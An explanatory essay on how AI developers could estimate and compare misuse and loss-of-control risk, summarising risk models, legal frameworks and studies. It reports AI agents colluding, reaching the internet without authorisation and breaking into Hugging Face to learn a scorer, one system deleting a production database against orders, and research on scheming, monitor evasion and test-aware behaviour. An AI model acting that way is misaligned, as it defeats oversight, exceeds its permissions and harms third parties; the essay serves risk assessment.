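In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available AI systems. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company could then compare the results with those of its own systems under the same method. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude systems declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's systems score better depends on how the test counts refusals. Each company had also developed its tests mainly on its own systems, which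 may have put the other's at a disadvantage.

Such tests can show that two AI systems behave differently under the same conditions. They do not include an attacker with a given amount of skill, money and time, so they are not enough on their own to estimate the probability of harm.

### What the law requires

European law comes closer to requiring this. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose AI could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to submit their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Under the Code, a company develops scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, uses them to model how the harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be in words instead of numbers. The company must also define measurable tiers of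 risk, including at least one that its AI system has not reached.

A comparison between developers would need all of these steps, but the Code lets each company write its own scenarios, choose its own risk model and define its own tiers. Two companies can comply even if one assesses the risk from a lone graduate with a small budget and the other assesses the risk from a trained team.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. The law gives every company the same definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets how much harm counts, but it doesn't specify who the attacker is, how they attack, or what help they have.

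A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine may discourage companies from making precise commitments, since a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that it failed to act "as appropriate". Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires all developers to assess the same scenario, whereas the Bank of England gave every bank the same carbon price.

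## Risk models for AI misuse scenarios

Even if a law required every AI developer to assess the same misuse scenario, each would still need a risk model to estimate harm from test results. The risk model is the counterpart of a climate model. Developers use it to assess the AI system, as a bank uses a credit model to assess a loan.

The basic risk model for misuse multiplies four factors:

yearly expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

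The analyst estimates the harm once without the AI system and once with it. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, that 1 per cent of attempts succeed without AI, and that a success causes $2 million of damage. Two developers then estimate the harm with AI:

| | Without AI | First developer | Second developer | First developer, more actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
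| Attempts per actor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million | $50 million |

When both developers assume 100 actors, their estimates differ by $30 million. If the first had assumed 250 actors instead, both would have reported $50 million, which would have hidden their disagreement about how much AI helps an attacker. Similarly, the results of climate models A and C matched only because each model ran a different scenario.

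The disagreement may stay hidden even if both developers also publish their estimates of harm without AI. If the first developer assumes 250 actors with or without AI, its baseline is $25 million and its AI system doubles the harm, whereas the second developer's system multiplies it by five. But if the first developer assumes that AI attracts 150 of those actors, its baseline is $10 million and both developers report a fivefold increase. Readers can then find the disagreement only by comparing the factors one at a time.

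AI developers already do some of this work. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the technique and the estimated impact. But it considers limits on risk itself hard to apply reliably, because future risks are so uncertain. The Forum also acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition of "significant" uplift.

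### From a test score to an amount of harm

The most detailed public method comes from SaferAI, which scored companies' safety frameworks. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into six steps.

**Choosing scenarios.** A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started with categories that gave 560 combinations. They kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to become worse with AI.

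The chance of success usually has to be broken down further, because an attack has several stages. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a network, then a 40 per cent chance of reaching the important files, then a 10 per cent chance of avoiding detection long enough to do damage, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 per cent. The 40 and 10 per cent figures apply only if the earlier stages succeeded. If the attacker can try two independent routes at one stage, with chances of success p and q, the chance that at least one works is p + q − pq.

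Narrower stages are easier to match with a test of an AI system, but they can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges a whole attack implicitly allows for many ways of carrying it out, and a list of stages will miss some of them. Two experts may also imagine different methods for the same stage, and their combined answers would then describe an attack that no one would carry out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing stages when a further split would add more error than it removes.

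**Estimating the baseline.** The analysts use past cases and other data to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot planted errors, and smaller mistakes may be harder to notice.

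**Picking indicators.** An indicator is a measurable property of an AI system that helps to estimate a factor. The best indicators would probably come from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI. But these studies are expensive, and their results soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks instead, because anyone can run them cheaply on many AI systems. They rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five tasks to mark levels of capability.

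Experts have to judge how indicators such as benchmark scores relate to factors such as the number of criminal groups, because no data connect them. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to complete a particular stage, given the hardest task that the system can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

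A simulation combines the experts' estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected harm, which supports claims such as "a 90 per cent chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert preserves the links between that person's answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 2 per cent chance of success, and another expects 200 attempts with a 4 per cent chance. They predict 2 and 8 successes, an average of 5. If the computer mixed the two experts' answers at random, the average would fall to 4.5 (150 attempts × 3 per cent), because it would often pair one expert's high figure with the other's low one.

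The connection between benchmark scores and factors is the most useful part of the method for comparing developers. Once experts have defined it, an analyst can enter a new AI system's scores without consulting them again. If two developers used the same connection and the same baseline, any difference in their results would come from the scores.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and against large companies, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites. The paper measures harm as economic damage in dollars.

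The team considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find. The team compared three levels of capability: the baseline, the best AI systems of October 2025, and an AI system that could solve every task. The best results the team used for October 2025 were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench.

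The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and asking it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

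In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing showed the largest relative increase. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the most important factor, and the simulated experts' reasons for this included a greater risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

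The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of actors or the damage, the average of an expert's distribution is

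average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 attacks and a range of 5 to 105. The weighted average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 105) / 6 = 25. With AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to 8 to 16, so the average falls to 12. The estimated harm falls by about half even though the expert's best guess rose. These two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

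### Where human and simulated experts parted

Ransomware against small companies was the only scenario that both the human and the simulated experts estimated. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

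Moderate differences in the estimates of actors, attempts and damage can produce such a gap, even when estimates of the chance of success match well, because the equation multiplies these quantities. If a simulated expert's estimate for each of the three is half the human expert's, total harm is an eighth as large. If each is 70 per cent lower, the total is about one thirty-seventh as large.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder. The greater disagreement about quantities may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline,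 and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because all five were the same AI system with different instructions. Their answers were also less consistent in one respect, since they sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although they knew it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans considered extreme outcomes more likely as AI improved, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern.

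Nobody knows which group is more accurate. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low. Murray and colleagues accept this possibility and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts can say which ones they would change. A comparison between developers would raise another problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates and was also one of the AI systems whose scores defined the state of the art, so a rival company might reasonably object to having Anthropic's product judge its risks.

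### One scenario in depth: computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, took a simpler approach to a single scenario in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They estimated that two worms that destroyed or locked data in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both relied on powerful, leaked attack code that a government agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti concluded that writing such code is the main obstacle for other attackers, and asked what would happen if AI removed it.

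The scenario assumes a test has shown that, with access to AI, a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers can produce this kind of code in three months of full-time work. It also assumes by default that anyone can download the AI system and that the system has no safeguards. The test result gives a developer a much clearer condition than "significant" uplift because it specifies who the attackers are, how long they work and what share succeed.

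The risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that an attacker is capable of launching a worm by the chance that at least one attacker in the class would be willing. The product, pᵢ, is the chance of an attack from that class within a year. The expected damage from the first major attack is

expected damage = (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)) × damage per attack

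The term in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one attacks would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent. Adding the two chances would give 30 per cent, because it would double-count the years in which both attack.

This risk model includes the number of actors in the willingness figure for each class instead of making it a separate factor. Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect that a separate factor might have been better. It would also have made their results easier to compare with SaferAI's, since someone who thinks there are twice as many hackers can change one number in SaferAI's equation but would have to re-estimate willingness in this model.

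They filled in the factors themselves and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in summer 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters replied. In the second round, the following winter, only 4 experts replied. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures, which ranged from $1 billion to $150 billion per attack.

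The risk model gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. The authors, the experts and the superforecasters usually agreed to within a factor of ten, but they disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause the damage, especially with AI. They also disagreed about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Some of their disagreement is therefore not visible in their similar totals, as with the two developers' $50 million.

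The survey predates Claude Mythos, an AI system previewed by Anthropic in April 2026 that was much better than earlier systems at writing attack code. The median respondents had expected AI to reach the assumed test result around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts too cautious, and cannot rule out that a system as capable as Mythos would reach that result if anyone could download the system without safeguards. The damage estimates remain usable because they depend on the test result, not on when AI achieves it, although defences may have changed in the meantime.

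### How much two benchmarks can show

Phishing had the largest estimated increase of SaferAI's nine scenarios, but it depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. The estimators had to use an AI system's skill at technical puzzles to guess how well it would write a convincing email. Their estimate may be right, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

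Murray and colleagues count this among the limitations of their work. They asked experts to consider what else an AI system could probably do if it could solve a given task, not just the skills in the task itself. They would prefer to use several indicators for each factor, but this would require many more estimates. An expert makes five estimates per factor with one five-level benchmark, but would face 25 combinations of levels with two. Uplift studies would measure some factors more directly, but nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage, and no study can measure an AI system that does not exist yet.

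Benchmarks are a reasonable starting point, but a narrow test can make comparisons between developers misleading. If one company's AI system is better at puzzles and another's is better at persuasion, a shared risk model based on puzzles will rank the first as more dangerous even for phishing, where persuasion matters more. Using the same test for every developer makes the results consistent but does not correct this error.

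Both studies also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. Two AI systems with equal abilities would therefore receive the same estimate even if one had much better safeguards. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers can still get around them, but they note that an analyst could multiply the estimate by the chance of gaining access. In the worm survey, the median response was that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

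### Asking experts for the total

An analyst could show experts everything known about an AI system and ask them to estimate the total damage it will cause, instead of multiplying estimates of each factor. The experts could consider things that the equation leaves out, such as a new kind of attack or a government's response. If they agree about each factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the equation, and an analyst who only multiplied the factors would miss that disagreement.

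Murray and colleagues reply that a self-contained question is easier to answer, and that separate factors show which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk. Defenders can use this to decide what to protect, and evaluators can use it to decide what to test. Murray and colleagues concede that an expert's overall judgement can include possibilities that a list of stages omits.

Halstead and Righetti used both methods, so their survey offers some evidence. Under the assumed test result, the median expert's estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold to 41 per cent, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15 per cent. Assuming no further AI progress, the experts' answers implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year and the superforecasters' about $1 billion, which roughly fits the historical record.

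But when asked for the total damage from all such worms in 2026, respondents gave median answers of $15 billion and $10 billion, assuming no further AI progress. Smaller attacks could explain part of the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and they find these totals implausible. Past damage suggests a total of about $1 billion a year. The answer to a direct question can therefore depend heavily on its wording.

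The survey had too few respondents to show which method is more accurate. A direct estimate is a useful check on a risk model, because a large gap between their results suggests that the model's equation omits something important. But if two developers each publish only a direct estimate, an outsider cannot tell which factor they disagree about.

### When attackers and defenders adapt

The harm equation treats its factors as independent, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the number of actors probably depends on the chance of success. In the first developer's estimate, AI doubled the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. If the higher profits then attracted another 50 groups, harm would rise to 150 × 5 × 0.02 × $2 million = $30 million instead of $20 million. Murray and colleagues left this link out to keep the calculation manageable, and suggest that later risk models include it.

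Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, and companies that lose money to attacks have a reason to spend more on security. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their risk models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say others can extend the models to include such defences. The estimates therefore describe what could happen before defenders catch up, and are likely to be too high for later years if defenders do.

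Timing is central to the worm study. AI can help attackers exploit a flaw and software companies write a repair more quickly, but it does less to make users install the repair. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that, for widely used software, 90 per cent of users install a repair within two weeks to three months. They expect the risk to rise during this gap. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit as companies release new software already checked with AI, but the long-term balance is unclear. The study's risk model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might change the damage from later ones by prompting better security or inspiring imitators.

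Two developers could use the same equation and still reach different risk estimates because one considered the first three months after release and the other the first three years. To make their estimates comparable, they would have to agree on the period, the attackers, and what defenders do during that time.

Murray and colleagues want to test their estimates by publishing predictions before uplift studies and comparing them with the results. The estimates can also be checked against records of real attacks. One of their ransomware risk models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, attacks will rise by an amount that should be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appears, the risk model is probably wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminals' habits both change from year to year, and there is no control run in which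 attackers work without AI.

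## Scenarios for loss of control of AI systems

An analyst can begin a misuse scenario by specifying the attackers' skill, money and target. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself takes the harmful actions. Developers would have to agree on what "loss of control" means before they could assess the same scenario. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events, called the term "poorly defined to date".

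### What counts as losing control

The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a difficult but successful recovery would count.

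The choice of definition affects how developers classify incidents that already happen. One AI system deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it not to change anything. This is loss of control on a literal reading of the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the international report's definition, because people regained control easily. If two developers recorded the same events but used different definitions, one could report several losses of control a year and the other none.

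Definitions also differ on whether control can be lost gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people passively cede control, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A gradual loss has no obvious date, so its probability in a given year is hard to define.

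### Three degrees and twelve scenarios

To organize these definitions, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Degree | Meaning | Economic damage | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
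| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate. Four end in human extinction, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four involve war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

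Each scenario's place on their graph depends on its estimated damage:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The lower threshold of $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government risk assessment, lies at 62. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, lies at 71. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points.

Stix and colleagues used the same damage figure for both severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show an event that is high on one scale and low on the other. An AI system that copied itself to thousands of computers and then did nothing would be very persistent but hardly severe. Stix and colleagues consider the two measures roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios, but accept that economic damage may not be a perfect proxy.

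They also conclude that "loss of control" does not refer to events that cause less than $1.4 billion in damage, since none of the 12 scenarios is that small. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios are more likely to describe a catastrophe than a deleted database, and because the requirement for a damage estimate removed 28 of the original 40 scenarios. Deviations are also the only degree of loss of control that happens often enough for developers to count, so a comparison without them would discard most of the available data.

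### What a reference scenario would have to fix

A degree of severity is still far from a scenario that two developers could both assess. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an organisation uses an AI system, what means of acting on the world it has, and what it has permission to do. For a comparison, developers would also need to agree on the oversight, the outcome and the time span. An invented example might look like this:

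| What the scenario fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Access and permissions | The AI system can run code and install approved software, but has no internet access |
| Task | It writes and tests software for AI research, and some of its tasks are impossible |
| Oversight | A specified monitoring program checks every action, and a person reviews alerts within a day |
| Outcome that counts | The AI system gains access to another organisation's computers without permission |
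| Time span and scale | One year and 10,000 runs |

Developers would then estimate the probability that the outcome occurs at least once in that period. Expected harm, the result of the misuse equation, works less well here. If the harm from strict loss of control is put at $550 trillion, a probability of one in a million gives an expected harm of $550 million, and one in ten thousand gives $55 billion. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart, so the dollar figure would be little more than a guess.

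The number of runs matters as much as the number of months. If each run has an independent chance p of producing the outcome, then

chance of at least one in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 9.5 per cent over 10,000 runs and 63 per cent over 100,000. Two developers with equally safe AI systems would report very different risks if one used its system ten times as much. The formula also fails if AI systems help each other, because the runs are then no longer independent.

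A scenario can also specify too much. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how an AI system that does AI research could escape its developer's control. It assumes that the system is highly capable, has goals its developer does not share and is inclined to pursue them covertly. These assumptions help to identify possible pathways, but a developer assessing its overall risk also needs to estimate how likely they are to hold. Suppose that two developers each see a 50 per cent chance that their system would escape control if it had such goals, but one sees a 1 per cent chance that it has them and the other 20 per cent. Leaving aside other causes, their overall risk estimates are 0.5 and 10 per cent, but both would report 50 per cent under a scenario that assumes such goals.

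### A study with 400 simulated cases

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 AI systems from eight companies through the same simulated scenarios to see whether short, cheap tests could predict which systems would fail.

The short tests comprised 29 tasks, which measured 13 traits in three groups. Misaligned motive includes self-preservation and telling users what they want to hear. Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons. Monitoring evasion includes deception and sabotage. Each group receives a score between 0 and 1, and the three are multiplied:

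loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

An AI system that scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the three groups would have a total score of 0.12. Huang and colleagues multiply the scores because they assume a system needs all three to escape control, so a zero in any group makes the total zero.

The simulations covered four kinds of risk, with five scenarios for each. Each scenario had 20 cases that differed only in surface details. Another AI system, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor and reviewed the record of each run. A case counted as a failure only if the tested system achieved the harmful objective and the monitor did not detect this. For each scenario, Huang and colleagues calculated a score from the relevant traits and compared it with the failure rate.

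| Kind of risk | What the AI system might do | Correlation between score and failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misevolution | Develop its own abilities beyond authorised limits | 0.51 |
| Malicious competition | Undermine other AI agents to gain an advantage | 0.55 |
| Covert scheming | Pursue a hidden objective while appearing obedient | 0.62 |
| Cooperative subversion | Work with other AI systems to get past restrictions | 0.64 |

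Across all 260 pairs of system and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. When Huang and colleagues averaged each system's failures over all scenarios and compared that average with its overall score, the correlation rose to 0.84. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, about 32 per cent for the pairs and 71 per cent for the averages. The score is therefore a much better guide to which systems fail often than to how a given system will do in a given scenario.

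Even the 0.84 is uncertain. A standard calculation that treats the 13 systems as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the systems belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the 13 are not fully independent and the effective sample is probably smaller, as with related climate models.

Splitting the score into factors helps explain differences between models, much as splitting climate sensitivity into feedbacks does. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its higher score for monitoring evasion. Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar overall scores for different reasons.

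The score is not a probability, however. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 per cent of the cases, although no system scored above 0.17. The failure rates are not probabilities of real loss of control either. They depend on the monitor, and some scenarios included instructions that pushed the AI system towards the harmful objective, so a failure could partly reflect the system following instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the score only against contained simulations and that more realistic ones are needed. Their study shows that developers could run a common set of scenarios and compare the results, but nobody has yet tested a way to turn those results into a yearly risk.

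### Why the estimates are harder than for misuse

Halstead and Righetti could check their estimates for computer worms against the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. There is no such record for bounded or strict loss of control, and a few years without an event are weak evidence of how likely one is. Even if the yearly chance were 45 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of five years without an event. AI systems also change so much in five years that data from the early years are of little use for estimating the current risk.

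Experiments can fill only part of the gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rates the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence's quality and direction, not a probability. No study scored highly on external validity, meaning how well its results carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to run a study with high external validity responsibly.

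The ratings also depend on how researchers measure a property. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because a system may have memorised the test answers. Huang and colleagues gave their 13 systems an average situational awareness score of 0.71 out of 1. Newer AI systems may explain some of the difference, since Uuk and colleagues covered systems only up to mid-2025, but the two groups also used different tests.

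An AI system that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, whereas a climate model calculates the same physics whether or not its results will be compared with observations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos considered the possibility that it was being tested, and that it did so more often in scenarios relevant to loss of control. Suppose that a system misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of the relevant tests, evaluators will observe a rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the rate when it suspects nothing.

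In misuse, much of the risk also comes from outside the AI system. Developers could agree on the number of criminal groups and their motives, and then disagree only about how much AI would help those groups. In loss of control, the motive is a property of the system being assessed, so a common scenario that specified it would assume part of what the assessment is meant to find out. One developer's evidence about its own system's motives may not apply to another's system.

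### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The findings are limited because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July.

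This incident was loss of control under a literal reading of the Code, but not under the international report's definition, because OpenAI stopped the agents. Under Apollo's scheme, it would be a deviation unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. Evaluators therefore cannot use it to determine the probability of a catastrophe, but they can use it to test a risk model on a smaller outcome. They could give the model only the information available on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its tests after an outage, and ask for the probability that agents would break into an outside company's computers within a month.

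The records from before that date contained strong warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first unauthorised internet access, through OpenAI's software store, to 26 May. The company's technical report adds that agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff linked to the cybersecurity test, but they decided that the run did not need to be stopped. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI system had solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

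Given all these records, a reasonable risk model should have assigned a substantial probability to a break-in. But the people in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A model given only their information would probably have produced a much lower probability, and the error would have come mainly from its inputs.

The scale of the incident would have been harder to foresee. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that even after OpenAI disclosed the incident, she expected only a few agents to have escaped separately. A risk model that treated runs as independent would also have underestimated the scale.

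Climate modellers do something similar when they simulate the past, but they give the model the actual greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions as inputs. This tests whether the model responds correctly, not whether anyone could have foreseen the eruptions. An evaluator could test an AI risk model twice, first with the actual conditions of July, such as the impossible tasks and the shared software store, and then with only what staff knew. If the model did well on the first test and badly on the second, the developer would need better monitoring more than a better risk model.

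Hindsight is a problem in both fields. Modellers tune climate models partly to the record that the models later reproduce, and anyone building an AI risk model now already knows what happened in July. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure.

A historical climate run also provides 172 years of data from around the world, whereas the break-in is a single event. Suppose one developer had put the monthly chance of a break-in at 1 per cent and another had put it at 30 per cent. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower totals are better. For July alone, the first developer scores 0.98 and the second 0.49. Adding ten months without a break-in brings the totals to 0.98 and 1.39, and the first developer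 then has the better score. A fair test would therefore have to include the periods and test runs in which nothing happened, as well as the incidents that companies chose to publish.

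## How a common scenario exercise for AI developers would work, and where the climate comparison fails

Several groups have written AI scenarios for other people to use, but mostly to help governments plan, not to compare developers' risk estimates. Of these groups, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, comes closest to climate practice. Its team worked on "reference scenarios" for advanced AI from August 2024 to April 2025. The team took inspiration from the SSPs, among other projects, because the SSPs combine storylines with modelled figures for society and the economy.

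CFG started with 25 factors that could change the course of AI and narrowed them to nine, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of all others. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios from this work, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

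A developer could not use these scenarios to estimate its own risk, because two of the nine factors already contain much of the answer. One is whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. The other is whether anyone knows a reliable way to make AI systems share their developers' goals. CFG also left out worlds in which people can download powerful AI systems but large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense for planning, but someone who judged the odds of misuse by counting the remaining worlds would get too high a figure.

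GO-Science, the British government's science office, had a similar aim when it wrote the five scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. Conversely, a commentary in the journal *One Earth* urges climate researchers to build AI into the SSPs, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI).

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes an institution that comes closer to a common exercise. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. One possible scenario is an AI system that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. The plans would let people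 compare responses to such an event, but not how likely each developer thinks it is. The same library could also be used to compare those likelihood estimates.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, presents 107 test scenarios. Choong and colleagues used a language model to expand these from six uses of AI that finance specialists had named, such as reporting suspicious transactions, and people reviewed the results at each of three stages. Every scenario lists the same elements, including the users, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The scenarios concern everyday business, not catastrophes, but Choong and colleagues raise an unanswered question that applies to both: how similar must two scenarios be for a comparison between AI systems to be valid?

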